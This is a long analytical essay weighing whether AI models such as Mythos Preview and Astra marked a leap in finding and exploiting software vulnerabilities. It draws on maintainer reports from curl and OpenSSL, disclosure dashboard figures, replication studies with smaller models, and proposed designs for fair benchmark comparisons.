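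Judging whether Astra was also a jump requires looking at the evidence behind its rating. On OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which contains 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it wrote a complete exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI ran or commissioned this work, but it is reasonably good evidence that Astra was both a large improvement on Sol and over the threshold.

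OpenAI's description of Astra's ability changed slightly within two days. On 1 September, the company said that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop "ways to exploit them". On 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) said "new ways to exploit them". The word "new" would be accurate in a loose sense if Astra wrote a new exploit for a new flaw. Saying that Astra can develop a new exploitation technique would be a much bigger claim, and the results OpenAI published on 1 September don't describe such a technique.

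## Looking for a change in how security work is done

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the targets and conditions for most of the exploits described so far. Another way to judge a claimed leap is to ask whether the professionals who find and fix flaws now work differently. Such a comparison should record which stage of the work delays the rest, since a team that can't check its existing reports gains nothing from receiving more. It should also record the expert hours spent on each confirmed flaw, the training the work requires, the cost of each finding, and the time from discovery to a patch or an attack.

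Suppose a small project receives 100 reports, and an expert needs 2 hours to check each one, or 200 hours in total. If 5 of the reports are valid, the expert spends 40 hours checking for every real flaw found. If 80 are valid, that falls to 2.5 hours. This would greatly change the expert's job, even if all 80 flaws were buffer overflows of a kind programmers have known about for decades.

Better reports can leave the project with more work. If each real flaw takes 10 hours to fix, the first batch needs 50 hours of fixing and the second needs 800. Including checking, the total rises from 250 hours to 1,000, while the share spent on checking falls from four-fifths to one-fifth.

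### How long continuous fuzzing took to change the work

Before OSS-Fuzz, a maintainer who wanted to fuzz a project had to set up the fuzzer, keep it running and collect the crashes. OSS-Fuzz took over those jobs. Each report included an input that reproduced the crash, so maintainers could check it quickly. They still had to write the fuzz drivers and fix the code.

This change was slow, even though the service was free to the projects it accepted. The service took about five years to grow from 47 projects to 650, and people had to write the drivers until August 2023, almost seven years after the launch. By that standard, the seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement are a short time for security work to change greatly.

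### curl's worthless reports, and then too many good ones

curl's experience resembles the invented example. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* recounts that Daniel Stenberg was "fed up" with AI-written bug reports in 2025 and was still complaining about their quality at the start of 2026. At the end of January, the project stopped paying for reports. It also moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and moved back on 1 March without restoring the payments.

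By May, Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality reports from researchers who used AI effectively. Ending the payments may have helped by removing a reason to send careless reports, but it can't explain a similar change at OpenSSL. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation calls the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling". He says Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify the flaw right away, which greatly reduces checking time.

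The better reports overloaded curl's maintainers too. In July 2026, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg wrote before the break that they had been under huge pressure for about four months. That pressure had probably begun by March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most of the people sending reports would not have had access to that model anyway.

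Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* describes another change to the project's rules. Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the less serious flaws, but says the maintainers could not keep up otherwise. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Researchers were already running AI tools on each new set of fixes to look for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did this before a release than after.

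Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on OSS-Fuzz, has found both a serious flaw and many minor ones in curl. In September, before the service's public launch, an Anthropic employee used it to find a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, although he thinks a successful attack is unlikely. A Mythos scan four months earlier had reported no memory errors. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

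Then, on 5 November, the scanner sent 45 vulnerability reports at once. The results appear in a post by Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

At the invented rate of 2 hours per report, checking these would take 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability, but only 2.2 hours for each problem worth fixing. So whether the scanner saves time depends on what the project wanted from it. Stenberg thinks the reports are high in quality but call bugs vulnerabilities far too often. The project had also recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the scanner's score. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix themselves.

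Users had never run into many of the reported problems. Still, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with 188 published in its history up to early May. The two figures overlap, but people were almost certainly finding real flaws much faster than before. curl's maintainers also use AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says the code they accept would be worse without these tools.

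### From candidate to patch in Project Glasswing

Anthropic's own figures trace flaws through each stage. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that progress on software security used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them. The figures below cover its scans of open-source software. The May numbers for reports and patches come from the company's dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November numbers come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

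| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, maintainers had fixed more than five times as many flaws in total as they had by May, but the number waiting for a fix had still tripled. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers had little time to spare, that some had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched, including those slowest to fix.

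Anthropic's checking was also a bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94% real, but fewer than a third of the real ones had reached maintainers after this review. The rest include duplicates and flaws that Anthropic did not yet have the capacity to report. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, without the same independent check.

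The 94% is also more generous than it looks. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers also consider the flaws less serious than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers agreed with Claude much less than Anthropic's contractors did in April. Maintainers know better how people use their software, though an overloaded maintainer also has a reason to rate a flaw lower.

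Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes look like "a staggering failure". This comparison is unfair to Anthropic because the 37,966 findings include every crash or suspicion that Claude produced before anyone checked it, and maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them.

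The number of fixes is also disputed. VulnCheck's count of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings rose by only 15 between September and November, while the number on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and wondered whether anyone was reviewing the ledger properly. Even on the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

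Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which mainly shows that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck disagrees, taking the increase as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Better evidence for VulnCheck's concern is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

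### Sending unchecked reports and shortening deadlines

On 8 October, Anthropic responded to the backlog by launching OSS Scanner, which sends reports to maintainers with no human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The new service removes the wait for Anthropic's review by leaving maintainers to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

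Penetration testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The scanner did far worse at curl, but the two tests measured different things. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports as low severity, and curl's maintainers were deciding what deserved a security advisory, whereas the testers used Anthropic's criteria.

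The second change is shorter disclosure deadlines at Anthropic. From 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch, down from 45. The 135-day limit used earlier to judge the size of a lead therefore becomes 60 days for serious flaws. Anthropic says it is making the change because AI now helps to write fixes and another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw.

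The second reason has some support because AISLE and Anthropic independently found the same OpenSSL flaw. The first is harder to reconcile with the backlog. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update. But if other maintainers don't get faster, more flaws will become public before a fix exists.

### Companies that fix their own code

Mozilla, which has paid engineers who know the code, did much better than most of the open-source projects. In Firefox 150 alone, it fixed all 271 of the Firefox vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as had been found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. The increase may partly reflect a larger search, but Mozilla still had to repair every flaw.

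How quickly a flaw is patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model found the flaw. Anthropic reported in May that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. The company attributes the speed to customers fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure.

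Other partners' results are also known mainly through Anthropic, which sells the model. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, told Anthropic that it had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and that the model gave fewer false positives than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, shipped a release with over five times as many patches as usual. These partners are customers with early access, and their accounts don't include the hours or money spent. The Palo Alto Networks figure is the most useful because outsiders can count the patches in a release.

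In October, Anthropic gave a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by partners between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners who answered were the ones who found the most. The total also doesn't measure how many of the flaws the partners fixed.

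### What reaches the official catalogue

VulnCheck counts 93,450 entries added to the CVE catalogue in 2026 up to 9 November. If Anthropic's total is right, its partners found more flaws than that in four months, and at least 35,000 of the partners' flaws, more than a quarter, can't have reached the catalogue by then. A company often has no reason to publish a flaw in software that only it runs. Maintainers can also publish a GitHub advisory instead of a CVE entry, or as well as one. Anthropic counts 503 of these advisories and 230 CVE entries for its open-source findings.

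curl shows how the extra volume affects the people who supply the catalogue. The project assigns its own CVE numbers, but Stenberg says it can't just ignore minor vulnerabilities, because the reporter can appeal and somebody else will then assign the number. In February 2026, one reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees disputes of this kind, about a bug that curl had fixed in December. MITRE asked curl for its reasons again in May and June, and agreed with curl on 24 June. The dispute had taken more than four months.

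Every new CVE entry also makes work for security teams around the world, who have to decide whether to update their software. Stenberg responds by refusing more entries for flaws that are unlikely to hurt anyone. This makes sense for curl, but it means the number of entries can change when a project moves its threshold, even if the number of flaws stays the same.

### What attackers have done

On 11 May 2026, Google disclosed the clearest documented case of attackers benefiting from AI. AJ Vicens of Reuters reports that Google had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a zero-day and planning to exploit it on a mass scale. Google called this the first case of its kind. It is good evidence that criminals had begun using AI to find vulnerabilities, but one case doesn't establish how common this was. Vicens doesn't say which model the group used, so the discovery can't be attributed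 to Mythos Preview.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview may have delayed its use by attackers, but the restriction was imperfect. TechTarget's *Claude Mythos Preview and the new rules of cybersecurity* mentions early reports that a small group of unauthorised users reached the model through a third party soon after its release, though access alone is not evidence of an attack.

Several practitioners told Vicens in May that the fears were overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, accepted that the model was "a real technical advance" but said what was known about its use in the field didn't justify the reaction. A vulnerability researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was validating the flaws, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former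 FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour and that most threats didn't use AI at all.

These opinions are mainly about whether attacks would increase soon, and they are compatible with a large jump in AI's ability to write exploits. If criminals can already break in with stolen passwords or old flaws, a better way to write exploits may not change their habits for some time. The same researcher said that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowers the skill required. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, thought that getting the most from the model still took a good scaffold and a lot of computing power, so beginners might not benefit as much as experts.

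By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks that used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This suggests that attackers had made little use of Anthropic's published discoveries. It is much weaker evidence about how attackers themselves use AI, because they have no reason to report the flaws they find, and defenders may not notice a careful attack.

### How much a change in practice says about a model

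The best evidence that a new capability matters is a change in practice, such as a maintainer giving up a private process because of overload or a company shipping five times its usual number of patches. Benchmarks can't show such changes. On this evidence, the main constraint in many open-source projects had moved from finding flaws to checking and fixing them by the autumn of 2026.

But it is hard to tell from this evidence which model caused the change, or when the ability appeared. The pressure on curl began before Mythos Preview was announced. Alan Osborne, head of security at the payments company Paysafe, told TechTarget that most organisations already found more vulnerabilities than they could fix. The shift away from discovery as the main constraint was therefore well under way with earlier models, although Mythos Preview and its successors probably sped it up.

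Price, access and publicity can change practice even when capability stays the same. Anthropic gave its partners free usage and scans open-source projects at no charge, so some organisations may have searched their code in 2026 only because it was free. Anthropic also says that Project Glasswing prompted many organisations to scan their own software with generally available models. An increase in patches after April might therefore be due mostly to the announcement rather than the new model. However, restricted access kept most researchers and attackers from using Mythos Preview, which would hide some of the effect of a real leap in capability.

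OSS Scanner could help separate these causes. If more projects apply than Anthropic can scan at once, it could scan them in random order. An outside group could then compare the projects scanned early with those still waiting, measuring expert hours per confirmed flaw and days from report to released fix. Scanning some of the early projects with an older model would also show how much of any difference came from the newer one.

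## Testing other explanations: earlier models, better scaffolds and more spending

Mythos Preview's discoveries would be weak evidence of a jump in capability if Opus 4.6 would have made most of them with the same code, scaffold, budget and attention. Anthropic didn't publish that comparison for its best-known finds. Outsiders ran their own tests, but mostly with other models and scaffolds and on flaws they already knew about, which limits what their results can show.

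### Eight small models and one FreeBSD function

Within two days of the announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, had tested small, cheap models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested on the 17-year-old FreeBSD overflow recognised it. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort, whose company sells a system built around such models, concluded that the lasting advantage in AI security work comes from the system rather than the model.

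The models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave each one only the function that contained the flaw, and explained that it handled credentials from the network and that the length value came from the incoming data. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. In the picture viewer example, this would be like giving someone only the caption code and telling them that the caption's length comes from the file.

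The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even with a hint about how the code handles very large numbers. One of the eight models explained the whole flaw, a second explained much of it, and a third labelled the code robust. So at least one small model could explain Anthropic's subtlest example, but a user couldn't have expected the same from an arbitrary small model.

Critics objected that isolating the code removes the need to search for it. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and replies that a good scaffold narrows the search. Anthropic's scaffold does this by ranking files before the agents start, but each agent still has to search a whole file without being told which value is dangerous.

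### How many of the alarms would be real

A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. Chase Brower, a commenter on X, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times each on both the flawed and repaired versions. All 18 runs on the flawed version found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version wrongly reported one.

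Suppose a scanner with that false-positive rate examines 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and catches all ten. It also flags two-thirds of the 9,990 sound functions:

9,990 × 12/18 = 6,660 false alarms

10 ÷ (10 + 6,660) = 0.15% of alerts are real

At 2 hours per report, an expert would spend over 13,000 hours confirming ten flaws.

Fort's data support the figure of 12 in 18, and a seventh model also failed its only reported run. But the data don't establish the rate for a whole codebase, because every run tested the same function. That function still copied a stranger's data into a small space and differed from the flawed version by one added check. Most functions look far less suspicious, so the rate across a codebase is probably much lower.

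Three of the models were wrong every time, while GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right all three times. That is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a 60% false-positive rate would get three right answers about 6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120b also wrongly reported a serious flaw in a short Java program that Fort used in another test.

Even if the scanner flagged only 1% of the sound functions, it would still raise about 100 false alarms for the ten real flaws, and only about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

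### Scanning whole files and whole kernels

Fort then removed much of the help in *System Over Model*, which describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a small model. In one call, the model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. In another, it looks for flaws. It then reviews each finding in several more calls, and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner never runs the program.

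Fort tested it on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, again with six models and three runs each, though not all the models were the same. The models found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in only one run of 18. That is far fewer than 12 in 18, but the test counted only false reports of that flaw, so a model could have made other mistakes about the file and still passed.

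The scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel gives a better idea of the workload. It covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner reviewed them. AISLE sorted these by confidence and examined the best 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real bugs, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer had already confirmed. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. AISLE spent under $100 on model calls for all of this work, including an OpenBSD scan.

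This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws in a large codebase without anyone telling them where to look. It is weaker evidence that they would have found Anthropic's flaw in practice, because that flaw would also have needed to rank among the 30 or 40 findings that somebody examined. Fort's post doesn't report a rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects such a simple scanner to miss many of AISLE's own discoveries in OpenSSL.

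Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, got a very different result from stronger models. Its *Needles and haystacks* describes eight tests for each of five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with little instruction beyond finding the vulnerability in a file. The models reportedly found neither the FreeBSD flaw nor the OpenBSD one when they had to read the whole file. But GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of its runs inside AISLE's scanner.

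The scaffold probably explains most of the difference between those results. An analyst who tested GPT-5.4 only with Semgrep's simple prompt would greatly underestimate it, and any new model would then look like a bigger advance than it was. But Fort already knew about the flaw when he built his scanner, and he tuned its prompts for memory errors in C and C++. Mythos Preview's scaffold didn't have the advantage of being designed after the flaw was public.

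*Antiproof* (2026) reports stronger results with an older model. Its system, also called Antiproof, used GPT-5.3-Codex to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw for $0.46 and the FreeBSD flaw for $1.73. The model came out in February, before either flaw was public, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. But the researchers knew which flaws they hoped the system would find. The system could also find flaws that weren't in Anthropic's announcement. Its scan of 50 widely used projects has led to 12 CVE entries so far.

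*Antiproof* describes its total of under $612 for OpenBSD as 33 times cheaper than Anthropic's $20,000, but the two sums paid for different work. Anthropic's covered about a thousand open-ended runs, which found several dozen other flaws. The smaller sum paid for validating findings that static analysis had already produced.

Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* also used older models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, on findings from five projects. Vidoc concluded that public models already had the capabilities Anthropic described, but its standard was generous because it counted "meaningful traction" on a finding as well as full reproduction.

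### Why exploits are harder to explain away

The replications are much weaker on exploits. Fort asked several small models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which defences were missing, and they gave sensible general answers. He then told them that the full attack was too large for the available space. None reached Mythos Preview's solution, although some suggested alternatives. Nobody ran these attacks, so we don't know whether they would have worked. Fort thinks the creative step of working around the space limit may be where models like Mythos Preview differ from the rest.

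A better comparison is the outside work in which people guided Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* says the model produced two working exploits in about four hours on 29 March, nine days before Anthropic's announcement. FreeBSD had already published the flaw, but an older model could do the technical work in this case.

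That seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at writing exploits by itself. Both can be true if human guidance supplied what the model lacked. Some of Mythos Preview's advantage would then come from choosing the next step and recovering from mistakes.

More spending is also a poor explanation for the gap on exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the Firefox flaws, and on ExploitGym it made almost no progress after the first half hour. A better scaffold might have helped more, as it did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but one success in 41 flaws is still far below Mythos Preview's 18.

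### Why the last tool to search curl looked weak

Before the Mythos scan, curl had already received 200 to 300 fixes for problems found mainly by tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI. These fixes probably covered a dozen or more vulnerabilities with CVE entries. The Mythos scan added only one, of low severity. Curl's team rejected four other findings, of which three were behaviour already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with very few mistakes.

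In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He also gave reasons not to rely too much on the count of bugs found: the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, and bugs differ in importance. curl is also a single codebase, and he accepted that the model might do much better elsewhere.

A small example shows how much the order of searching matters. Suppose a program has 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. An old tool finds two-thirds of the remaining easy flaws and none of the hard ones. A new tool finds every easy flaw and half of the hard ones. After each search, the maintainers fix everything the tool found.

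| Search | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by an old tool | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Second, by another old tool | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Third, by the new tool | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The new tool finds the fewest flaws, although it would have found 95 in the original program, compared with 60 for an old tool. The fair comparison is with an old tool that also searched third, which would have found about 7. For curl, nobody published the results of running an earlier tool on the same version of the code that Mythos scanned.

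The result divided security professionals. Stenberg says in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that countless people responded by calling curl one of the most scrutinised codebases there is. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others expected more from a model with such a reputation. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organisations with access to the model, which he didn't name, had told him of similar results. One commenter thought it highly unlikely that the scan had found the only remaining vulnerability.

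That commenter was right. In June, AISLE announced six more CVE entries for curl. AISLE called one of them the oldest issue ever reported in curl, and it was very likely in the code that Mythos had scanned. Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. Mythos searched after other tools had, which can explain why it found less than they did, but not why later searchers found so much more.

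The later searchers had other advantages. Stenberg says curl received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent, which means many people were searching with many tools. Mythos had made only one scan, and he doesn't give its cost. The scan's report also described curl as one of the most audited C codebases in existence and called new findings in its most heavily used parts unlikely. A model may stop early after predicting that it will find nothing, as Opus 4.7 did on some ExploitGym tasks. The curl result is therefore good evidence that one Mythos scan can miss many flaws, but weak evidence about how Mythos compares with an older model given the same effort.

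The same difficulty affects AISLE's later comparisons with Anthropic. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities for each company and says AISLE found its three after the maintainers had patched Anthropic's showcase flaw. He adds that April's OpenSSL release gave AISLE five credits and Anthropic one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

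Maintainers assigned those credits, so they are more reliable than a company's own totals. But Fort concedes that he doesn't know whether Anthropic searched all of OpenSSL, and neither company publishes what it spent there. The credits show that AISLE could compete at discovery on two difficult targets. Fort limits his claim to that, and says Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general.

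### More serious CVEs and a much larger budget

A rise in serious CVE entries looks like much stronger evidence for a leap. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, or about 2.4 and 3.6 times the baseline.

The rise coincided with a large increase in effort. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in model credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total investment. The count depends on both the effort and the model:

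flaws found = number of searches × average flaws found per search

An increase from 100 flaws to 362 could come from running 3.62 times as many searches with the same model, from running the same number of searches with a model that finds 3.62 times as many flaws per search, or from running twice as many searches with a model that finds 1.81 times as many per search. We can't tell from the count alone which of these happened.

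The second search of a program usually finds fewer new flaws than the first, so spending might have to rise much more than 3.62 times to produce the same increase. Spending could well have risen that much, because some companies may have spent very little on AI searches before April. We can't tell from the $100 million, since it is a maximum and partners may have used free credits more freely than their own money.

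It is also uncertain when the vulnerabilities were found and which models found them. CVE entries often appear some time after discovery, so April's entries don't correspond exactly to that month's searches. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, but this doesn't separate Mythos Preview's contribution from that of the other models.

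Records of what each partner spent on each model would make it much easier to test whether extra spending explains the results. If Opus 4.6 had found one serious flaw per $1,000 of computing in March and Mythos Preview had found three per $1,000 on similar code in May, extra spending couldn't explain the difference. Epoch AI had no such records and didn't settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the advantage probably lay mainly in fewer false positives and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

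### What a fair comparison would need

The comparison should start with code that has no published flaws and is either private or written after every model's training cutoff. Every system should search the same original version, so that none is at a disadvantage from searching last. Old and new models should each run in several scaffolds, including a simple one like Anthropic's, a file-by-file scanner like AISLE's, and one that the model's developer has tuned.

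The researchers should set equal budgets in money and record results at several spending levels. AISI's token cap helped keep older results comparable but probably held back newer models, and a single spending limit could do the same. They should also run each combination several times, because a single run can succeed by luck.

Experts should check the reports without knowing which system wrote them. AI-written reports are often recognisable by their length, so somebody should first rewrite them in a standard format. The researchers could also include repaired code, as Fort did, to measure false alarms directly.

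If Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by a similar margin in every scaffold, the model would be the best explanation for the gain. If Opus 4.6 did as well in the best scaffold as Mythos Preview did in a simple one, a better scaffold could have produced the same gain. If Opus 4.6 caught up only with five times the budget, Mythos Preview's advantage at discovery would be its lower cost, and that advantage could shrink as older models got cheaper.

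The main result should be the cost per confirmed flaw, including the time experts spend checking reports. Suppose an old model costs $1,000 to run and a new one costs $5,000. Each finds 10 real flaws, but the old model produces 200 reports and the new one produces 20. If each report takes 2 hours to check at $100 an hour, the total cost per confirmed flaw is $4,100 with the old model and $900 with the new one.

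| | Model cost | Checking cost | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $1,000 | $40,000 | $4,100 |
| New model | $5,000 | $4,000 | $900 |

The new model costs less than a quarter as much overall, even though it finds no more flaws and costs five times as much to run. This is why Epoch AI's point about false positives matters, and why comparing token prices can be misleading.

### The nearest studies so far

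Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) come fairly close to this design in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, where "harness" means scaffold. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on 150 files from a production system whose flaws weren't public. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run for some of these combinations.

| Model | Confirmed vulnerabilities | False-report rate | Model cost per vulnerability |
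|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 65.0 | 20.3% | $1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 121.0 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.0 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

Opus 5 found only 18% more vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and cheaper models from other developers found more than either. On this codebase, then, newer models didn't bring a sudden jump in discovery. The study didn't test any Mythos model, so it doesn't show whether one would have done much better. A single run also missed vulnerabilities, since an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. Even two runs of the best model found only 60.4% of the 265 vulnerabilities that all the models found between them.

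The study also tested how much instructions and extra information help. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80 vulnerabilities and GLM-5.1, an older open model, found 30.5. A detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's total to 86.5 and GLM-5.1's to 71.5, narrowing the gap from 49.5 to 15. An outsider who saw only GLM-5.1's totals might easily have attributed the increase to a new model.

But with the better prompt, GLM-5.1's cost per run rose from about $13 to $71, and its false-report rate from 13.3% to 28.4%. Improving a scaffold often makes a model do more work, so in a study without a fixed budget, some of the improvement credited to the scaffold may come from extra spending.

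Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that different models ran in different agent software, that budgets weren't equal, and that the costs exclude the independent checking. Models from another developer reviewed the findings, and where possible a working proof of concept provided further confirmation. That is more rigorous than trusting the original model, but it isn't blind review by human experts.

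*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models the same budget. Each model searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel without source code and could write up to three million tokens per part. A model listed as SoL found 116 unique bugs, Opus found 56, and Grok found 25. Three open models found between 13 and 19 each, and Luna found 4.

If SoL and Luna are the GPT-5.6 models of those names, this nearly reverses one of the results above. Luna found slightly more than Sol in 150 selected source files, but only about a thirtieth as much in Windows. On average, each model inspected only 9% to 27% of a target's functions, so choosing where to look was probably a large part of the job. This supports the critics of AISLE's first test, because it shows that cheap models can do very well on code that a scaffold has already narrowed down and still fall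 far behind on a large target.

Costs differed even when models used the same number of tokens. DeepSeek's model had the lowest cost, at $11 per unique bug. It found fewer bugs than Grok, 19 compared with 25, but their estimated rewards were higher, at $68,000, and its discovery cost was a twentieth of Grok's.

*SWE-Test* (2026) compares scaffolds as well as models, and includes older and newer versions of three model families. Tasks with the full budget allow 24 hours on the same hardware. This design is useful, but runs of equal length can cost different amounts, each combination gets only one attempt per task, and all seven models come from Chinese developers.

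Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one kind of flaw, which lets a website's users open other people's records. An earlier Claude model found 69% more of these flaws with the same precision. The test conditions were unequal, which weakens this evidence against Mythos. Semgrep used an AI judge for Mythos and a fixed matching rule for the others, ran Mythos inside a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and had no breakdown of what the Mythos scan cost.

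None of these studies compares Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with the same scaffolds, unseen code and budgets. Anthropic could arrange that comparison by giving an outside group access to both models and letting it publish whatever it finds.
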